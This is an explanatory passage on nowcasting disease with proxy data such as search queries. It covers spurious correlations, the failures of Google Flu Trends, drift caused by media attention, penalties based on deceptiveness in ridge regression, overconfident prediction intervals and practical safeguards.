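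| Unrelated series tried | Typical highest correlation, 52 weeks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 50 million | 0.68 |

The figures in this table are medians and assume the candidates are unrelated to each other. If the analyst also accepts negative correlations, the figure for 1,000 candidates rises to about 0.46. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows the effect in simulations of 60 observations, in which the largest chance correlation was higher among 6,400 series than among 800.

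If a proxy has a correlation of 0.43 with the baseline's errors in the old data, the model learns a coefficient that appears to reduce the error variance by 19%. When the proxy is only noise in new data, the same coefficient increases the error variance by 19%.

Ordinary significance tests do not help detect misleading proxies, because they assume the analyst chose the proxy before looking at the data. Freedman (1983) showed this for regressions with many predictors, none of them related to the outcome. When the analyst drops the weakest-looking predictors and refits the model, R² remains high and the test of the whole model becomes highly significant.

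A fair test compares the best-performing proxy with the best result that chance would produce. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) shows how to calculate this benchmark, including for combinations of several predictors. For seasonal diseases such as flu, a cruder check is to correlate each candidate with the disease's figures from a different year. A proxy that matches the wrong year almost as well as the right one is probably following the season. The analyst can also choose proxies using one set of weeks and measure the gain on later weeks that played no part in the choice.

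### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google's engineers compared 50 million search queries with CDC's figures on influenza-like illness in nine regions and kept the 45 that fitted best. Estimates based on those queries had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures in 42 weeks the engineers had held back for testing.

Flu levels change slowly and repeat every winter, so Google's 128 weeks of training data for each region contained only a few separate epidemics, and anything that peaks in winter will match them. If those weeks had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated series would typically have reached a correlation of only about 0.47, too low to explain a fit that good. Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, examined the 100 best-fitting queries and found that a third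 had little or nothing to do with flu. Six of these, including searches for antibiotics, were among the 45 in the model, and "high school basketball" was just outside it. The 42 test weeks covered another ordinary winter, so testing on them could not expose such queries.

The 2009 pandemic was the first real test of Google's flu model, because it began in spring. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the model did not detect the first wave. After Google revised it, the model tracked the second wave better. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates rose to more than double the CDC's figures.

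Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, describe this critique as the most cited study of these errors. The errors were also predictable, since an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. Combining Google's estimates with past counts therefore corrected much of the problem. The mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends alone, 0.311 for past counts alone and 0.232 for both.

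Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues criticized Google Flu Trends but did not reject search data. Their reply to researchers who worked with Twitter, titled *Twitter* (2014), states that the faults of Google Flu Trends are not inherent in the field.

In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the Google Flu Trends model from the original search data, with help from Google's Flu Trends team, and refitted it before each season. During 21 weeks of large overestimates from December 2011, the query "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus, accounted for an average of 24.5% of the estimate, compared with 17.5% for "flu symptoms". The model added all the queries into one index, so it could not reduce the weight of "rsv" alone.

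The rebuilt model had an average percentage error of 20.4%. A model that used only CDC figures at least two weeks old had a lower error, 14.3%, although the two averages cover slightly different periods. A regression that fitted a separate coefficient for each query, and shrank those coefficients toward zero, had an error of 11.9%. The best model, which grouped similar queries and allowed for nonlinear relationships, had an error of 10.8%. This fell to 7.3% when Lampos and colleagues added the old CDC figures.

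Even this model relied on coincidences. Around the peak of the 2012–13 season, searches for basketball injury reports were its most influential group, with an influence of 62.3%, compared with 31.5% for the main group about flu. The basketball searches were a sign that it was winter. Relying on them did no harm that year, but a flu outbreak in May or a cancelled basketball season would probably have made the model's estimates less accurate.

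Kandula and Shaman tested how much past counts could have improved Google's published estimates. Each week they fitted a random forest to the latest three CDC figures and four Google estimates, using the CDC data available at the time. The table shows the mean squared error for the week that CDC had not yet reported, averaged over the United States and its ten health regions. The gain is relative to a time-series model of past counts.

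| Season | Past counts | Google Flu Trends | Google corrected with past counts | Gain over past counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 | 32% |
| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 | 19% |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 | −43% |
| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 | 19% |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 | 36% |

The correction removed 89% of Google's error in 2012–13. Kandula and Shaman conclude that simple regression could have prevented the extreme failures and that the critics were too harsh. They are right about Google's estimates as one input among several, since the estimates helped in four seasons out of five. But in 2012–13, a health agency would still have done better without them. The gain is 29% without that season and only 10% with it. The two models also differ in ways other than the search data, so not all of the difference is due to Google.

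### Drift and media attention

The reason Google's estimates drifted upwards is still uncertain. News coverage of a severe season may have led healthy people to search for flu. Google's search engine also began to suggest related searches in 2011 and, in 2012, to list possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased the number of flu searches per case.

*Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance* (Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of drift. The signal can change, for example if more people go online and each infection leads to more searches. The systematic noise can also change, for example if a television programme makes people curious about a disease they don't have. Google searches for measles in the United States were ten times higher in early 2015 than at any other time in five years, but measles cases had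 peaked in 2014.

A brief surge in searches caused by news coverage can cancel many weeks of small improvements. Suppose the baseline has a typical error of 50 cases, and adding a proxy reduces the mean squared error by 20%, from 2,500 to 2,000. The proxy's coefficient is 0.02 cases per search. If a news story causes 5,000 extra searches, the nowcast rises by 100 cases. The expected squared error that week is 2,000 + 100² = 12,000, which is 9,500 more than the baseline's. At an improvement of 500 per ordinary week, it takes 19 weeks to offset this loss.

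The same researchers propose a measure of this risk, deceptiveness, which is the share of a proxy's value that is noise. If u is the part that comes from illness, δ the systematic noise and ε the random noise, the deceptiveness in a given week is

(|δ| + |ε|) / (|u| + |δ| + |ε|).

If illness causes 9,000 of 12,000 searches, news coverage 2,500 and random variation the other 500, the deceptiveness is 25%. For a whole period, Priedhorsky and colleagues use the deceptiveness of the worst week, because one bad week is enough to mislead a health agency.

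A proxy can be highly correlated with case counts and also highly deceptive. Searches about basketball can follow flu closely for years, yet have a deceptiveness of 1 because flu causes none of them. Analysts cannot measure deceptiveness directly, because the data show only the total number of searches. They have to estimate it from other information, such as the meaning of the search term.

### An experiment with deceptive proxies

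In a 2019 paper, Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues tested whether knowledge of deceptiveness makes nowcasts more accurate. Their models estimated CDC's weekly figure for influenza-like illness in the United States over five seasons, from July 2011 to June 2016. They fitted the models to one, two or three of the first three seasons and tested them on the last two without refitting. A working system would refit every week, but they wanted a harder test to separate good models from bad ones.

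They first made 500 synthetic proxies whose deceptiveness they knew. Each was a weighted sum of the real flu figures, random noise and systematic noise, with average weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. In this experiment, deceptiveness meant the weight of the systematic noise alone. That noise came in seven patterns:

- **Media attention:** a burst of interest after each flu peak, bursts in one training season and both test seasons, or bursts in the test seasons only.
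- **Drift:** a slow change over all five seasons, or a move to a new level during the first test season.
- **Annual cycles:** a cycle that continued throughout, or one that stopped after the training seasons.

Three of these patterns (the late bursts, the late shift in level and the cycle that stopped) changed only after training ended. On average they made up about 44% of the systematic noise. Two proxies can be identical during training and diverge afterwards because one contains such a pattern. No correlation, significance test or cross-validation on the training data can distinguish them.

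The researchers also used real Google searches, based on Wikipedia's article on influenza and the 572 articles it links to. Removing rare searches left 457 query strings and 349 broader topics. They estimated deceptiveness by counting the levels of Wikipedia's category system between each article and the one on influenza. A distance of one level gave an estimate of 0.05, and the maximum of seven levels gave 0.95.

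They used ridge regression, but gave each proxy its own penalty:

sum of squared errors + λ Σ κ_i β_i²

Here β_i is the coefficient of proxy i, and κ_i grows with the proxy's estimated deceptiveness, so the model shrinks the coefficients of suspicious proxies more. Plain ridge regression sets every κ_i to 1. Of the four alternatives, three set κ_i to the deceptiveness, its square or its fourth power, and the last applies a low penalty to proxies below a threshold and a high penalty to the rest. To test the effect of wrong deceptiveness estimates, the researchers replaced part or all of each value with that of another proxy chosen at random. Three kinds of proxy, three training periods, five levels of accuracy and five regressions gave 225 models. The table shows the root mean squared error in the final season, in percentage points.

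| Model | Median error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ridge regression | 0.46 | 0.31–0.97 |
| Penalties based on good knowledge of deceptiveness | 0.35 | 0.15–0.65 |
| Penalties based on poor knowledge of deceptiveness | 0.41 | 0.24–2.7 |

Good knowledge cut the median error by 24% compared with plain ridge regression. However, all the models shared the same λ, and the special penalties were never above 1, so the models with special penalties also shrank their coefficients less overall. That may explain why even poor knowledge gave a lower median error than plain ridge regression. In the fairer comparison, good knowledge gave a median error 15% lower than poor knowledge. Poor knowledge was also far riskier, with a worst error of 2.7 points, which is large given that only 1–2% of clinic visits in a typical summer are for such illness.

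Across three measures of accuracy, good knowledge of deceptiveness improved the results by a median factor of 2.1 for synthetic proxies, but only 1.06 for Google topics. It did little to help the models predict whether flu would rise or fall from one week to the next. Penalties based on the fourth power were often worse than plain ridge regression. Priedhorsky and colleagues suggest that the real searches had less deceptiveness to correct, because they all came from articles linked to influenza, and that category distance is only a rough guide to deceptiveness.

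Searches related to the disease can also mislead a nowcast. The researchers fitted five simple models to searches such as "flu contagious" and "how long are you contagious". All five fitted the three training seasons well but greatly overestimated the next two peaks. A rule that selects searches by meaning can remove those about basketball, but it would keep these. None of the 225 models used past counts, so the experiment shows how to choose between proxies but not how much they add to a baseline.

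### Why the intervals become too narrow

A model usually sets the width of its prediction intervals from its past errors. A proxy that fitted past data well makes those errors smaller and the intervals narrower, and they stay narrow when the proxy fails, which makes the nowcast look more reliable than it is. In the example with 5,000 extra searches, the baseline's 95% interval is its estimate plus or minus 98 cases, and adding the proxy reduces this to plus or minus 88. Once the news story has pushed the nowcast up by 100 cases, the interval contains the true count only about 39% of the time.

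Choosing the best proxy from many candidates has a similar but milder effect. When a model uses the best of 1,000 useless proxies, its apparent error is about 10% smaller than the baseline's, but its real error is 9% larger. Its 95% intervals contain about 90% of counts.

In Paciorek's simulations where the proxy had both kinds of error, adding it did not make the predictions more accurate, but it reduced their average standard deviation from 1.04 to 0.89. That reduction was therefore unjustified, and interval coverage fell from 91% to 86%.

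Models built in two steps can also understate uncertainty. Lampos and colleagues first estimated flu from searches, then fed that estimate into a time-series model along with past counts. The intervals became much narrower, but the second model ignored the uncertainty in the search estimate. A single model for both steps would carry that uncertainty through. An analyst who keeps the two steps can set the width of the intervals from the errors of past nowcasts, made only with data available at the time. No method can allow for a kind of failure that has never occurred in the data, so the intervals will still be too narrow the first time a proxy fails in a new way.

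### Safeguards

The analyst should test the nowcast on data vintages, choosing the proxies, setting the penalty and refitting the model afresh on each past date. If the analyst chooses the proxies using the full history, the choice will reflect the chance correlations that the test is supposed to expose. The test period should also include something unusual, such as a pandemic, a severe season or a change in the rules for testing. Google's 42-week test period included nothing of this kind, and Kandula and Shaman's results would look nearly three times as good without 2012–13.

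Regular refitting lets the coefficients follow gradual drift, which may be why the model in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* still worked in the bad winter of 2012–13. Shorter training windows adapt faster, but the proxies must then explain more of the remaining variance to break even. Ten proxies need to explain about 10% of it with 104 weeks of data and 42% with 26 weeks. Refitting also has to wait for the official counts. Where these take months to settle, as they do for dengue, a proxy could mislead the nowcast for a whole season before refitting corrected for it.

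**An unusually large adjustment is a warning sign.** The adjustment is the difference between the nowcasts with and without the proxy, so it can be calculated before any official count arrives. In the running example, a gain of 20% means that the adjustment normally has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 50, or about 22 cases. An adjustment of 100 cases is 4.5 times that, which means either the outbreak has suddenly grown or something is wrong with the proxy. Checking the news and asking the data provider about recent changes can help determine which. Limiting the adjustment to about 45 cases would reduce the damage from a broken proxy, but it would also delay the response to a real surge.

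**Giving the proxy less weight than seems best limits the harm from a false surge.** Halving its coefficient keeps three quarters of the gain and cuts the squared error from a false surge to a quarter. In the example, the gain falls from 20% to 15%, but it takes only about six ordinary weeks, instead of 19, to make up for the error caused by the news story. Averaging the nowcasts with and without the proxy has the same effect.

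An agency that produces the baseline nowcast alongside the proxy nowcast every week can compare their errors as final counts arrive and return to the baseline if the proxy fails. A short run of bad weeks is weak evidence of failure, because over eight independent weeks a proxy with a true gain of 20% will appear to do harm about a quarter of the time. One very large error is better evidence, because a loss like the one from the news story would be extremely rare if the proxy still worked. A known change in how the data are generated, such as the 2015 benefit rules that distorted the Dutch claimant count, is a good enough reason to drop a proxy without waiting for errors.
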